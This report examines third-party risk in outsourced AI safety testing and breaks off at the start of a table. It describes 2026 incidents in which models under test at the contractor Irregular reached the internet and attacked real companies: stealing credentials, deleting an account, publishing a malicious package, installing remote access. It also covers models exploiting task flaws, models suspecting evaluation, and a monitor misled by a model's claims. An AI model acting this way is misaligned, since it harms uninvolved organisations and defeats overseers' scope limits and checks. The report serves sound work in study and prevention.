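# Third-party risk when AI developers outsource safety testing to external contractors

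## Why AI developers use outside safety testers

AI developers test new models for dangerous abilities before releasing them to the public. They do much of this testing themselves and give some of it to outside security firms, non-profit research groups and government institutes. A developer that relies on an outside tester takes on third-party risk, the risk of depending on an outside supplier for something it must get right. In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google reached the live internet during tests at one such firm, Irregular, and broke into the systems of organisations that had no part in the tests.

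An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Developers use the results to choose safeguards (the filters and monitoring that stop misuse of a released model) and to decide whether to release the model at all. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement and scheming (the covert pursuit of a model's own ends) among the subjects that outsiders test. Cyber evaluations measure how well a model can hack, because a model that can break into networks unaided could do the same for a criminal. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the company's first cyber evaluations to February 2025, when Claude Sonnet 3.7 attempted the 40 challenges in the Cybench benchmark.

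Those challenges were capture-the-flag exercises, which human security specialists also use for training. The tester hides secret information, called the flag, on a machine in a simulated network. The tester then gives the model a fictional scenario, in which it may play an employee of an invented company, and the model has to break in and retrieve the flag by any method it can find.

### One evaluation from start to finish

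An outsourced cyber evaluation begins when the developer gives the tester access to an unreleased model, often in more than one version. For o3, released in April 2025, OpenAI supplied early checkpoints (snapshots taken during training) and the final launch candidates, according to its answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025).

Developers often give testers a model with its safeguards off. A released model has classifiers, which are filters that detect and block requests for help with an attack. If these were left on during testing, a low score might mean only that the filters had worked, and the developer would learn little about what an attacker could do after getting past them. Some of OpenAI's testers work with a model both with and without safeguards, and some get a "helpful-only" version, which answers any request, including harmful ones. The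 Anthropic models in the 2026 incidents lacked classifiers and monitoring but kept their safety training, so they were not helpful-only. Even so, a model without those safeguards has less to stop it from acting harmfully, and Anthropic wrote afterwards that such testing is safe only if the evaluation is properly contained.

Someone then has to build the evaluation environment, meaning the machines, networks, fictional scenario and tools the model will work with. A contractor, an outside tester under a commercial agreement, typically does most of its work at this stage. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes one scenario in which the model has to help a malicious employee at a medium-sized company get sensitive data from a production database. The model must survey the company's systems, find and use private keys, extract the data and try to avoid detection. Irregular's engineers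 simulated the network and made up the company's name.

Two limits keep a model inside a test environment. Containment is a technical limit. If the network has no route to the internet, the model cannot reach the internet, however it interprets its situation. Scope is a statement, usually in the model's instructions, of which systems it may and may not act on. It works only if the model interprets it correctly and complies. A tester can loosen one limit and rely on the other. OpenAI (2026) reports that in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, deliberately gave models live internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would, while the task prompt named the simulated networks they were to attack. Irregular also defends controlled internet access for some tests, arguing that scenarios without it are less realistic because real attackers use the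 internet.

The developer, the contractor or both can write the prompt, which is the set of instructions a model receives at the start of a run. In Irregular's scenario, the prompt included the target's name and its addresses on the internal network. In the evaluations that Anthropic later examined, Anthropic told the model in its prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access. Omer Nevo, Irregular's chief technology officer, said in Globes' *Israel's Irregular at center of tech giants' hacking storm* that his firm could not see the instructions Anthropic had given the model in one of these cases. If he is right, the people who controlled the network could not check what Anthropic had told the model about it.

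The runs then begin, each of them one attempt by a model at one task. The record of the model's reasoning, actions and results is called the transcript. Irregular says a typical job involves thousands of simulations or more, on the model awaiting release and at least one older or otherwise comparable model as a baseline. It says results are due in roughly 48 to 72 hours, while an August 2026 profile of the firm in The Indian Express gives days or weeks, depending on the model and the test. A single run can last for hundreds of turns. Irregular sometimes scores how effectively the model hacks its target, and sometimes sets an impossible task and scores the techniques the model tries.

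Nobody can read all of this closely in three days. Automatic alarms help less than one might expect, because security software looks for signs of hacking, and a hacking test produces those signs throughout, even when it is going as planned.

The tester reports its findings to the developer, which decides whether to release the model. Irregular's account of its work on o3 and o4-mini, two OpenAI models from 2025, shows what a report can contain. When the models had a target's source code, they occasionally built their own copy of the target to practise on, a sign of some strategic planning. In other runs, they found a key piece of information and then ignored it. They could not solve the hard challenges, and Irregular concluded that neither model posed a significant risk as a tool for cyberattack. OpenAI cited the assessment in the system card, the safety document that accompanies a release.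 Irregular also recommends safeguards based on its scores.

### What developers gain from an outside tester

Only a handful of organisations have the technical skill to run security tests at the highest level, according to Sundeep Bhimireddy, head of AI at the startup Von. He named Irregular, the non-profit METR and Apollo Research, a public-benefit corporation. Antena 3's *Un mic startup israelian, în centrul incidentelor* carries his remarks from the American broadcaster CNBC. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points to classified fields in which a company may have neither the data nor the expertise to test its own model. Because there are few capable testers, competing developers tend to use the same one, which affects how likely they are to fail together.

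A second reason to use outside testers is that they bring more varied tests. Anthropic says that its partners supply more diverse environments and scenarios than it could build alone. A team that writes all its own tests tends to look for problems where it already expects them, and OpenAI describes outside testing as protection against "self-confirmation". For example, in work on ChatGPT Agent in July 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, found two new security flaws. CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker. On further analysis, it combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents and got past the product's protections about half the time. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company fixed the flaws within one business day of the report.

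Developers also use outside testers because regulators, customers and the public have reason to discount a company's opinion of its own product. How independent these testers are is debatable. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors and says that no payment depends on the result, which removes the most direct conflict of interest. But it also reviews and approves what they publish, and a testing firm that depends on repeat business from a few developers has a reason to stay on good terms with them, even if no payment depends on what it finds.

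### Contractors, non-profits and government institutes

Outside testers differ in who chooses them, who pays them and how much they may see, but the developer can usually decline their evaluations. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) observes that external evaluations of frontier models typically happen when the developer opts in or commissions and pays for them.

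A developer that hires a contractor such as Irregular chooses the firm, pays it and decides what access it gets. Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh company mentioned in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), also tests leading models before release. In a newer arrangement, the contractor's staff work inside the developer. In September 2026 Anthropic hired Accenture, a consulting group, to provide "embedded" evaluators with access comparable to an employee's. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for this work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. The article also mentions an open letter from evaluators who think embedded testers should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Anthropic wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*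 (2026) that it remains responsible for the safety of its models.

METR is the leading non-profit example. It is funded by donations and takes no funding from frontier AI companies or donations from their employees, though it does accept free use of the companies' models, which it calls "significant free tokens". It can also choose some of the models it evaluates, and it lists evaluations of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen as having had no company involvement. It still needs an invitation to test an unreleased model. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff, but not to customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside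 Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can demand narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public.

UK AISI is a state-funded government institute that works with OpenAI under a voluntary agreement. It has at times had much more access than an ordinary customer or attacker could get. When it tested OpenAI's defences against biological misuse in 2025, OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, helpful-only models and the reasoning of the AI monitors that watch for misuse, and switched off the system that would have banned the institute's accounts.

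Such deep access is unusual. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into black-box (the tester can query the model and read its answers), grey-box (the tester has a limited view of the model's internals) and white-box (the tester has full access and can retrain the model). It finds that outside testers often get only black-box access, and for days rather than weeks. UK AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

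### Irregular

Dan Lahav, a former AI researcher at IBM, and Omer Nevo, formerly of Google, founded Irregular in 2023 under the name Pattern Labs. In September 2025, Irregular (2025) announced that it had raised $80 million, led by the venture capital firms Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures, and that its annual revenue was in the millions of dollars. Investors valued the company at $450 million at the time.

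The Indian Express described it in August 2026 as a Tel Aviv company with roughly 45 employees. The data firm PitchBook counted about 35, and Nevo said 50 the following month. By any of these counts, the company is small for the work it does. Its clients include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and it sometimes runs dozens or even hundreds of instances of each developer's model at once.

The break-ins do not seem to have hurt Irregular commercially. Nevo told Globes that no client had left and that relations with clients had grown closer. He has an interest in saying so, but investors may share his view. Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* (2026) reported that the valuation under discussion in late September was more than three times that of a year earlier.

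### Wrong answers and harmful tests

The two third-party risks in outsourced safety testing are that a test could produce wrong results about the developer's model and that someone could be injured during the test.

A safety test can underestimate or overestimate a model's abilities. It can underestimate them if the model refuses the task, the task is broken, the harness (the software that gives the model its tools and memory) is too weak, or the budget is too small. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that when UK AISI raised the budget in a cyber evaluation from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text that models read and write), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. The playbook also describes an overestimate. METR measures the length of tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability,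 and it first estimated roughly 13 hours for GPT-5.4. Human reviewers then found that the model had earned some of its successes by exploiting flaws in the tasks or the scoring. Excluding those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours.

Outside testers also look for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly because it recognises that it is being tested. Apollo Research found little sign of this in GPT-5.5's answers. But in 52% of the samples, the model's reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an evaluation, which makes its good behaviour harder to interpret.

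A wrong test result causes harm later, when the developer relies on it and releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards or holds back a harmless one. Before then, the developer has some time to catch the mistake by comparing the contractor's result with its own tests or paying for a second opinion.

When a test causes harm while it runs, there is no such interval. The harm falls on an affected organisation, an outsider whose systems the model reached. That organisation never agreed to take part and may not know that anything has happened. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three organisations in its disclosure, and neither had noticed the intrusion. A test that causes harm can still measure a model's capabilities well, because breaking into a real company is fairly good evidence that the model can carry out such attacks.

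Removing a model's safeguards, using realistic targets and connecting to the live internet make test results more accurate, but they also make an accident more likely or more serious. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues named leaks of the developer's secrets and strain on its staff as the two main drawbacks of giving outside testers deeper access. They also noted that a malicious evaluator could use a model to mount a cyberattack. Their discussion of these risks does not cover an honest evaluator whose test accidentally attacks someone uninvolved.

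## Irregular: one test environment used on four developers' models

Accidents of this kind happened in Irregular's tests. The firm gave its main account of the cause in an August 2026 report, most of which is about the malicious-employee scenario described earlier.

The scenario belonged to one of the firm's most sophisticated sets of evaluations, which measure whether a model can plan and carry out a multi-stage attack without human help. The engineers who wrote it gave the fictional company a name that they believed matched no real organisation. Irregular says it normally checks such names against existing companies and websites. This time the check missed a real domain, whose site had weak security. The test machines also had internet access, which Irregular says it had not intended.

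In most runs, the model stayed at the internal addresses in its instructions, where the simulated target was. In a handful of runs, a model tried to get into the real domain, although nobody had instructed it to. Some models exploited vulnerabilities there, extracted credentials and reached a production database. One went on to a different site with a similar name and found publicly posted credentials.

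Irregular writes only that the models "believed" they were in a simulation. Their instructions are the likely reason. OpenAI says that its models, like Anthropic's, had been told that they were attacking a simulated environment and that they had no internet access. It is unclear from press accounts whether Meta's and Google's models had similar instructions.

### How the conditions combined

On a sealed network, it is harmless to use a fictional name that matches a real domain or to tell the model it has no internet access. The model may try the domain, get no answer and go back to the addresses it was given, and the statement about internet access is true. Once the connection was open, the model, whose task was to break in, could reach a real target that resembled the one in its instructions, and the now-false statement gave it a reason to treat that target as part of the exercise. In Anthropic's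 runs of this scenario, the model had also had trouble reaching the simulated target before it turned to the real one.

The open connection would probably have done little harm if the prompt had described it accurately and specified the permitted targets. Anthropic thinks its models would probably never have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly explained which systems were in scope. The matching name was not essential to the break-ins and mainly determined which organisation was attacked. Other Anthropic models broke into real companies without a matching name, through a public software registry in one case and a broad scan of internet addresses in another. All of the disclosed break-ins in Irregular's tests involved an open connection, and Anthropic concluded in a later reassessment that its own models' break-ins would not have happened on isolated machines.

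It is less certain how much the false statement contributed. Anthropic at first said its incidents happened because Claude believed the real systems were simulated. In the reassessment, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on what the model said it believed. When its researchers reran parts of one incident with clearer signs that the environment was real, the model still took offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. OpenAI and Google have also said that their models mistook real sites for part of the test. These claims are uncertain too, because OpenAI gave no evidence and the press reports on Google include none.

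### OpenAI

On 4 August 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had exploited a real website during a capture-the-flag exercise run by Irregular. The site's domain matched the name of the fictional target. The model was running with reduced safeguards. It appeared to use a basic vulnerability, then found credentials and used them to operate the site.

OpenAI did not name the model or the website, or say when the test took place. It also did not say whether the model had noticed any sign that the site was real, or what the model did if it had.

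A developer has little reason to invent a break-in by its own model, so there is little doubt that it happened. The extent of the damage is less certain. OpenAI relied on Irregular's investigation for its account of how the credentials were used and for the finding that nothing beyond the site's own data was affected. That investigation was unfinished, and Irregular had an interest in reporting little damage.

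OpenAI's model probably attacked the same organisation as one of Anthropic's. Irregular refers to a single domain that different models targeted, and says a few of its customers were involved. If so, competing companies' models intruded on one organisation because an engineer had unknowingly picked its name. Anthropic's model alone reached a database with several hundred rows of the organisation's production data.

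### Meta

A day later, Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given a Meta model internet access, according to *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal. The model then "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service", similarly to the cases already reported. Globes, citing CNBC, reported that Meta had learned of the incident from Irregular and promised a full report once it had gathered the facts.

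Reuters also cited a report by The Information, a technology news site, whose unnamed sources identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and said it had altered the internal environment of the company it breached. If so, the company would have to find and undo the changes as well as work out what the model had read. Meta confirmed neither claim in its statement, as Reuters quoted it.

This case has the least public detail of the three. In the quoted remarks, Meta said that a break-in occurred and that Irregular's environment was connected to the internet by mistake. It did not give the date of the test, describe how the model responded to any sign that the target was real, or mention a matching name. The evidence linking this case to the others is that Meta used the word "similar" and that an Irregular spokesperson told Reuters it was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic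 had disclosed.

### Google

Google's cases happened in May 2026 and affected three companies (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, Axios). They became public in September, when The Wall Street Journal reported them and Google confirmed the report. In one case, the fictional company again shared its name with a real one, and Gemini guessed passwords until it got into the real company's system.

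The other two break-ins came in further runs of the same test, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*. Gemini searched the web for the company's name and came across public repositories that held other companies' login credentials, which it used to get into those companies' systems. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* gives the same sequence, but both outlets took it from the Journal, so the support for it comes from Google's confirmation rather than from their agreement.

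Google is the only one of these three developers to have described how its model behaved when it encountered signs that a target was real. TechRadar's *Google's Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI 'capture-the-flag' testing* quotes Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, as saying that "in all three of these instances, the model stopped". Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, writes that Gemini reportedly retrieved no information from the systems. Google told the Journal that it did not regard the incidents as misalignment (behaviour at odds with what a developer intends), because the model had stopped once it understood what it was doing. Google did not identify the companies or say which model was involved, except that it was not its latest.

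Gemini had broken into a real system in all three cases before it stopped. There is also some reason to doubt that it would always stop. One of Anthropic's models abandoned an attack when it recognised a real target, but it usually carried on when Anthropic's researchers reran the incident from different points. Three stops in three cases are better evidence than one, but outsiders cannot tell how reliable the behaviour is without transcripts or reruns.

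Irregular told the Journal that internet access had been left available unintentionally, which would mean Gemini had no barrier to overcome. Several press accounts instead describe Gemini as breaking out of the test. Engadget, for example, writes that Gemini found a loophole and used it to reach the internet.

### Why nobody noticed

Irregular puts the incident rate at fewer than 1 in 10,000 "advanced simulations". At that rate, a reviewer who read every transcript from a job of a few thousand runs would probably have found no incidents. Anthropic's July review found a compatible rate, with incidents in six of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500, though Anthropic did not say how many of the runs used Irregular's environments.

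The incidents also usually came late in long runs. Each of Anthropic's involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. With results due within about three days, a break-in near the end of a run leaves little time for anyone to read about it. Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames 'Error'* reports that Dan Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, spoke at a Bloomberg conference in London and blamed human error and time pressure.

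Ordinary alarms were of little use because the logs were full of intended attacks. A monitor needs details of the particular test's design to pick out an attack on a real company. The models also do unexpected things, so a list of approved actions would not be enough.

All this explains fairly well why nobody noticed the break-ins, but not why nobody noticed the open connection, which existed before a model took its first step. Someone could have checked for it by trying to load a public web page from a test machine. Anthropic lists validating internet access paths among the precautions that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely, and says both companies could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. According to Globes, experts consulted by CNBC said monitoring could have detected the connection in time to stop the tests. On a network meant to be sealed,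 any successful exchange with a public address is a warning sign, whatever the model is doing, so a monitor can look for such exchanges without having to distinguish legitimate attacks from illegitimate ones.

Anthropic's earliest known incident dates from January 2026, but the companies did not find the cause until late July. Lahav called the fix "actually very straightforward" and said it took less than a day, presumably counting from the discovery. If the repair was that simple, the complexity of the tests is a weak excuse for taking months to find the cause.

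Security specialists were unimpressed by Irregular's explanation. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem*, Justin Elze, chief technology officer of the consultancy TrustedSec, said that monitoring seemed like a problem to solve before offering such a service. The article also suggests that Irregular may be contradicting itself by calling manual review insufficient for so much data while making more of it one of its main safeguards. This criticism seems a little unfair, because Irregular also calls manual review necessary and says it wants better tools.

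Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, had a better objection, about the company name. Irregular attributes the match to human oversight and says the domain was not widely known. It also lists among its lessons that someone may register a matching domain after a scenario has been written. Woodward reads these as a process failure, an unavoidable limitation and an accident of timing, respectively, and complains that Irregular does not say which applied. Oversight and obscurity could both have contributed if the search was hurried. But obscurity is a poor excuse, because anyone can look up a domain, however obscure. Irregular now plans to check names again before each run. That would catch a newly registered domain, but a check that missed an obscure one the first time could miss it again.

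### One issue or several

In August, Irregular wrote that the later disclosures all concerned the "same underlying issue" that Anthropic had made public on 30 July. It traced this issue to a single evaluation scenario and called the cases "not materially separate incidents". It said much the same after Google's confirmation. In *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, Constantin (2026) accepts this account and argues that the events suggest a problem with how developers manage a supplier, because they came from one misconfigured environment. If four developers had separately lost control of their models, that would suggest a problem with what models can do.

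Anthropic's account conflicts with the claim about a single scenario. Anthropic says each of the three incidents in its July disclosure "involved a different fictional capture-the-flag scenario". Only one had the matching name. In another, the model found a fictional company's instructions to install a software package that did not exist, and published a malicious package under that name on a real registry. In the third, the model could not reach its intended target and scanned roughly 9,000 others. If Anthropic is right, closing the malicious-employee scenario would not have prevented the last two incidents.

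Both companies say that the machines had unintended internet access, and Anthropic confirms that the same partner built all the evaluations concerned. This is good evidence of a common defect. Woodward replied to Irregular that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident", and the number of incidents matters to anyone trying to work out how many organisations were attacked.

Some of the disagreement may come from loose wording. Irregular's report says it focuses mainly on "incident 1", apparently the name match that comes first in Anthropic's list. It also says the issues arose in one evaluation "set", a term that could cover several scenarios. Irregular may have meant only that the OpenAI, Meta and Google cases repeated the name match. OpenAI's description supports this reading, and so does Google's, since all three of Google's break-ins came from the same test. Meta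 has said too little to tell. Even so, Irregular's report does not explain Anthropic's other incidents.

Some details still do not match. Irregular describes one case of a model straying to another site and picking up public credentials, while Google has confirmed two break-ins with such credentials. Irregular also said it had timed its August report to follow public comments from "all relevant customers", but Google, which had heard from Irregular in late July, did not comment publicly until September.

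Irregular has not published a total. On 7 August it declined to say whether the problem had affected clients other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). The report later that month put the number of cases at "a handful". People outside the companies cannot work out how many organisations were affected by adding up the separate disclosures, because some of the models probably attacked the same one.

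It is also unclear why the connection was open. OpenAI calls it a misconfiguration. Anthropic does too, but also describes a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular. A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards for evaluations that typically had internet access. Lahav attributes it to "a misunderstanding due to an error", which left the isolation controls set up differently from what was intended for these tests. Perhaps Irregular ran some tests with internet access and some without, and used the wrong settings for tests that its clients thought were offline. None of the companies has confirmed this, and Bloomberg notes that Lahav has disclosed few technical details.

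The fix depends on the answer. Checking the machines before each run would catch a wrong setting. But if the two companies understood the test differently, the machines could pass Irregular's check and still be connected when the developer thought they were not. Irregular's plans address both possibilities. It intends to document each test's setup and assumptions with its clients, and it has created an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. Woodward complains that the plans have no dates, named owners or criteria an outsider could use to verify them.

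### Whether realistic tests need the internet

Irregular defends controlled internet access by arguing that less realistic tests do less to reduce the risk of misuse after release. A model that cannot download tools, look up known weaknesses or search for leaked passwords may fail a task that it could complete for a criminal. Lahav still argues for controlled access to realistic online environments, and Bloomberg reports that UK AISI takes a similar view.

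Google's cases lend the argument some support. Leaked credentials in public repositories are common on the real internet, but a simulated network contains them only if its designer thinks to add them. A test on such a network might have missed Gemini's ability to find and use them.

But the argument supports access that a tester has chosen, limited and monitored. OpenAI says its tests were meant to be isolated, so in those runs nobody had weighed realism against risk. The tests also gained little from the accident. Irregular says the break-ins reveal nothing notable about any particular model, because the matching site was so poorly protected that most leading models could easily have exploited it.

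Giving models internet access deliberately is also risky. In the July tests that UK AISI opened to the internet, two developers' models went beyond the scope in 19 events, even though the prompt had listed some systems as off limits. The institute had not given the models rules for using the internet, and it identified this as a possible cause. It detected the activity three days after the evaluation began, according to OpenAI, and contained it within about an hour. Irregular's open connection, by contrast, went unnoticed for months, which suggests that people watch a connection more closely when they know it is there.

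A more basic difficulty is that realism makes it harder for a model to stay within scope. Anthropic points out that cyber tests commonly include realistic details, so a convincing target is not clear evidence that a model has left the simulation. One of its models spent a long time testing its connection and concluded that it was on a replica of the entire internet. Anthropic considers that conclusion biased, since most of the evidence suggested the internet was real. Even so, testers can rely less on a model to notice the difference as their simulations become more realistic.

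One compromise is to let test machines reach a short list of approved sites and block everything else. The model could then fetch tools without being able to attack arbitrary companies. The test would be less realistic, though the designer could plant leaked passwords inside the simulation. The designer would also need to allow downloads from the approved sites but block uploads. A software registry is an obvious site to approve, and one of Anthropic's models used a registry to get malicious code onto 15 real systems.

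Irregular believes that better use of existing safeguards could have prevented most incidents of this kind, but warns that this may change as models improve. There was already a precedent in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Disconnecting a test from the internet makes harm to outsiders much less likely, but a sufficiently capable model may still find a way out.

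## Anthropic: how safety duties were split between developer and contractor

Anthropic has published far more about its break-ins than OpenAI, Meta or Google have about theirs. It disclosed three incidents on 30 July 2026. In September it disclosed a fourth and published a long assessment, for which its researchers reran parts of the transcripts to find out why the models acted as they did. These disclosures are detailed enough to work out which safety duties Irregular held, which Anthropic held, and which nobody carried out.

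In all four cases, Irregular built the environment, and Anthropic's prompt wrongly told the model that it had no internet access. Anthropic also acknowledges that none of the prompts stated which systems were in scope.

### The four incidents

In July, Anthropic ranked the incident involving Claude Opus 4.7 as the most serious in its effects. The fictional company in the scenario shared its name with a real one, and the model attacked the real company in four runs. In the run that Anthropic's researchers studied most closely, Opus 4.7 took about 1,800 actions against the simulated target without success before it found the real one. It then downloaded the email addresses of the company's users, read chat histories and deleted an account. The attack ended when the company's server stopped responding. In July, Anthropic had mentioned stolen credentials and access to a database, but not the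 deleted account.

Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real, and said so 89% of the time when researchers paused the transcript at various points and asked. But 75% of the time it also said that it had authorisation. It could reach the company from the exercise network and the names matched, so it assumed that the organisers had arranged for the company to take part. When the researchers asked who had given permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that the permission did not. The model also found user accounts that Anthropic suspects were left behind by other AI instances, which could have been other runs of Opus 4.7 or another developer's model.

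The second incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install most Python software. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolation to inspect them. One of these companies leaked its credentials in the process, and the model used them to get into the company's live database. The model was preparing another package when its session timed out.

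Early in the run, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then dismissed this concern, partly because the year on the systems was 2026, which it took as proof that they were staged. When the security companies' scanners installed the package, it treated them as scripted actors in the exercise.

The third incident involved an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5. Partway through, the environment shut down the model's target machine because 24 hours had passed. The model searched for the machine, reached the internet and, after long testing, concluded that it was on a replica of the internet. It mistook neighbouring machines for other competitors' targets and broke into one that belonged to a real company, where it downloaded files and installed a way to control the machine remotely. It then recognised the company's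 name, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

The fourth and oldest incident happened in January 2026, when an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut itself off from its target by changing a network setting, which made the task impossible. The model recognized this and tried to end the run, but the command failed because Anthropic had misconfigured its own harness. It tried to end the run seven more times, and between attempts it broke into an outside party's machine, gained administrator control, made the machine easier to access and read one person's personal information. It stopped only when it had used up its token budget. The model treated whatever it could reach as part of the exercise, though it never claimed to be in a simulation. It raised the possibility of an unrelated victim in only 1% of its reasoning passages.

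In three of the four incidents, the model turned to outside systems after failing to reach or break into its assigned target. Mythos 5 may be the exception. It chose its plan early, and Anthropic is unsure whether the scenario's designers intended the solution to be publishing a package inside the simulation.

### Two searches of the transcripts

Anthropic began its search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. It halted its cyber evaluations the same day and found the first three incidents by the next day. The search covered 141,006 runs in which Anthropic thought Claude could have obtained internet access.

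Anthropic used AI agents for the search because it wanted to disclose quickly, and they missed a set of transcripts from runs that also turned out to have internet access. Staff found the set, which included the January incident, in August while assembling material for METR's independent investigation. The first search therefore missed the incident because it did not cover the relevant transcript, rather than because anyone misjudged it. This fourth incident brings the total to seven runs. The incident rate from July no longer covers all the known cases, and Anthropic has not said how many transcripts the missed set contained, which would be needed to update the rate.

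*Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, dates the disclosure of the fourth case to 9 September. By then Anthropic had run a second, much wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts, including non-cyber evaluations, training runs and the logs of subordinate agents. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts and found the four known incidents again, but no others of similar or worse severity. This result does not rule out milder cases.

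Anthropic found an example of an AI reviewer being misled by the transcript it reads. One of its existing monitors, built on Claude Opus 4.8, flagged only about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 incident, because the model repeatedly asserted that everything was simulated and the monitor also treated it as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. The second search did find the Mythos 5 incident, so it was less susceptible to this problem, but it may still have missed a less obvious case in which the model made equally confident assertions.

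The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that almost no other developer could search on this scale, and that Anthropic still took until August to find the January incident. A developer that searches less will probably find less, so a low count of known incidents is weak evidence that its tests were safe.

### What the reruns showed

Anthropic's researchers relied heavily on resampling. They cut a transcript off at a chosen point, changed some of the evidence in it and had the model continue many times. Another model then graded whether each continuation still included the action in question. If changing a piece of evidence changes how often the model takes that action, the evidence probably matters, regardless of the model's stated reasons. The method is limited because each rerun inherits everything before the cut, including any harmful steps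 the model had already taken, and because a Claude model had to invent the responses of outside systems in the longer reruns.

For Mythos 5, the researchers chose two points, one when the model was still exploring and one when it was about to commit to publishing the package. At each point they inserted technical details that made the internet look either more real or more fake. At the second point, the model said its target might be real in about 88% of reruns with the realistic details, up from about 11%. But it kept attacking in about 45% of reruns whether the details pointed to a real system, a fake one or neither.

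The model did change its behavior when told explicitly that the host was live on the public internet. It then never published the package by the original route, though in 22% of reruns it searched for a simulated way to do so. Anthropic calls the underlying fault recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when that could cause harm.

The company calls a second fault biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify what it is already doing. To measure this, researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident separately. The copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident itself, the model had clearly labelled evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. The two figures do not measure quite the same thing, because the researchers asked the fresh copies a direct question, while the original model was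 busy with a task. Anthropic also found signs of hidden doubt in the model's internal activity, but regards them as weak evidence.

The researchers also tried inserting a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, and the results bear on how testers should write prompts. Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since the reminder. Anthropic saw the same pattern in the Opus 4.7 and internal-model incidents, and suspects that a model's own recent activity makes it more likely to continue what it was doing.

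Opus 4.7 otherwise behaved quite differently. It acted against the real company in about 69% of unchanged reruns. Adding a record showing that the business was years old made almost no difference, probably because the model already thought the company was real. A banner on the company's system forbidding access cut the figure to about 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read and changed nothing. An explicit prohibition in the instructions cut the figure to zero.

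The internal model's decision to stop was less reassuring than it had looked in July. When researchers reran the transcript from the point at which the model had recognised the real company, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It might still have stopped later. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have stopped within a hundred actions about 43% of the time. Anthropic does not know whether the chances are independent, but neither possibility would reassure a company under attack. In other reruns, researchers offered the model a way to end an impossible task without penalty. When rerun from the point at which its target had gone down, the model accepted every time, within four turns.

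Separately from the reruns, Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario and ran models through it from the beginning. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. These actions included faking an identity, planting malicious software, deceiving a person and breaking into an outsider's system. The newer Claude Opus 5 took at least one such action in 31% of runs, and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

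The 82% does not estimate how often Mythos 5 would attack someone in an ordinary test, because the only solution to the task lay outside the permitted scope and an automated auditor was trying to draw out bad behaviour. In every harmful run, the model's output had also described the systems or the people in them as fake, which was true in this test. The comparison between models is more informative than the rate, because all of them faced the same kind of auditor.

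### Who controlled what

The table lists the main controls that could have prevented or shortened the incidents, as far as the accounts from Anthropic and Irregular allow.

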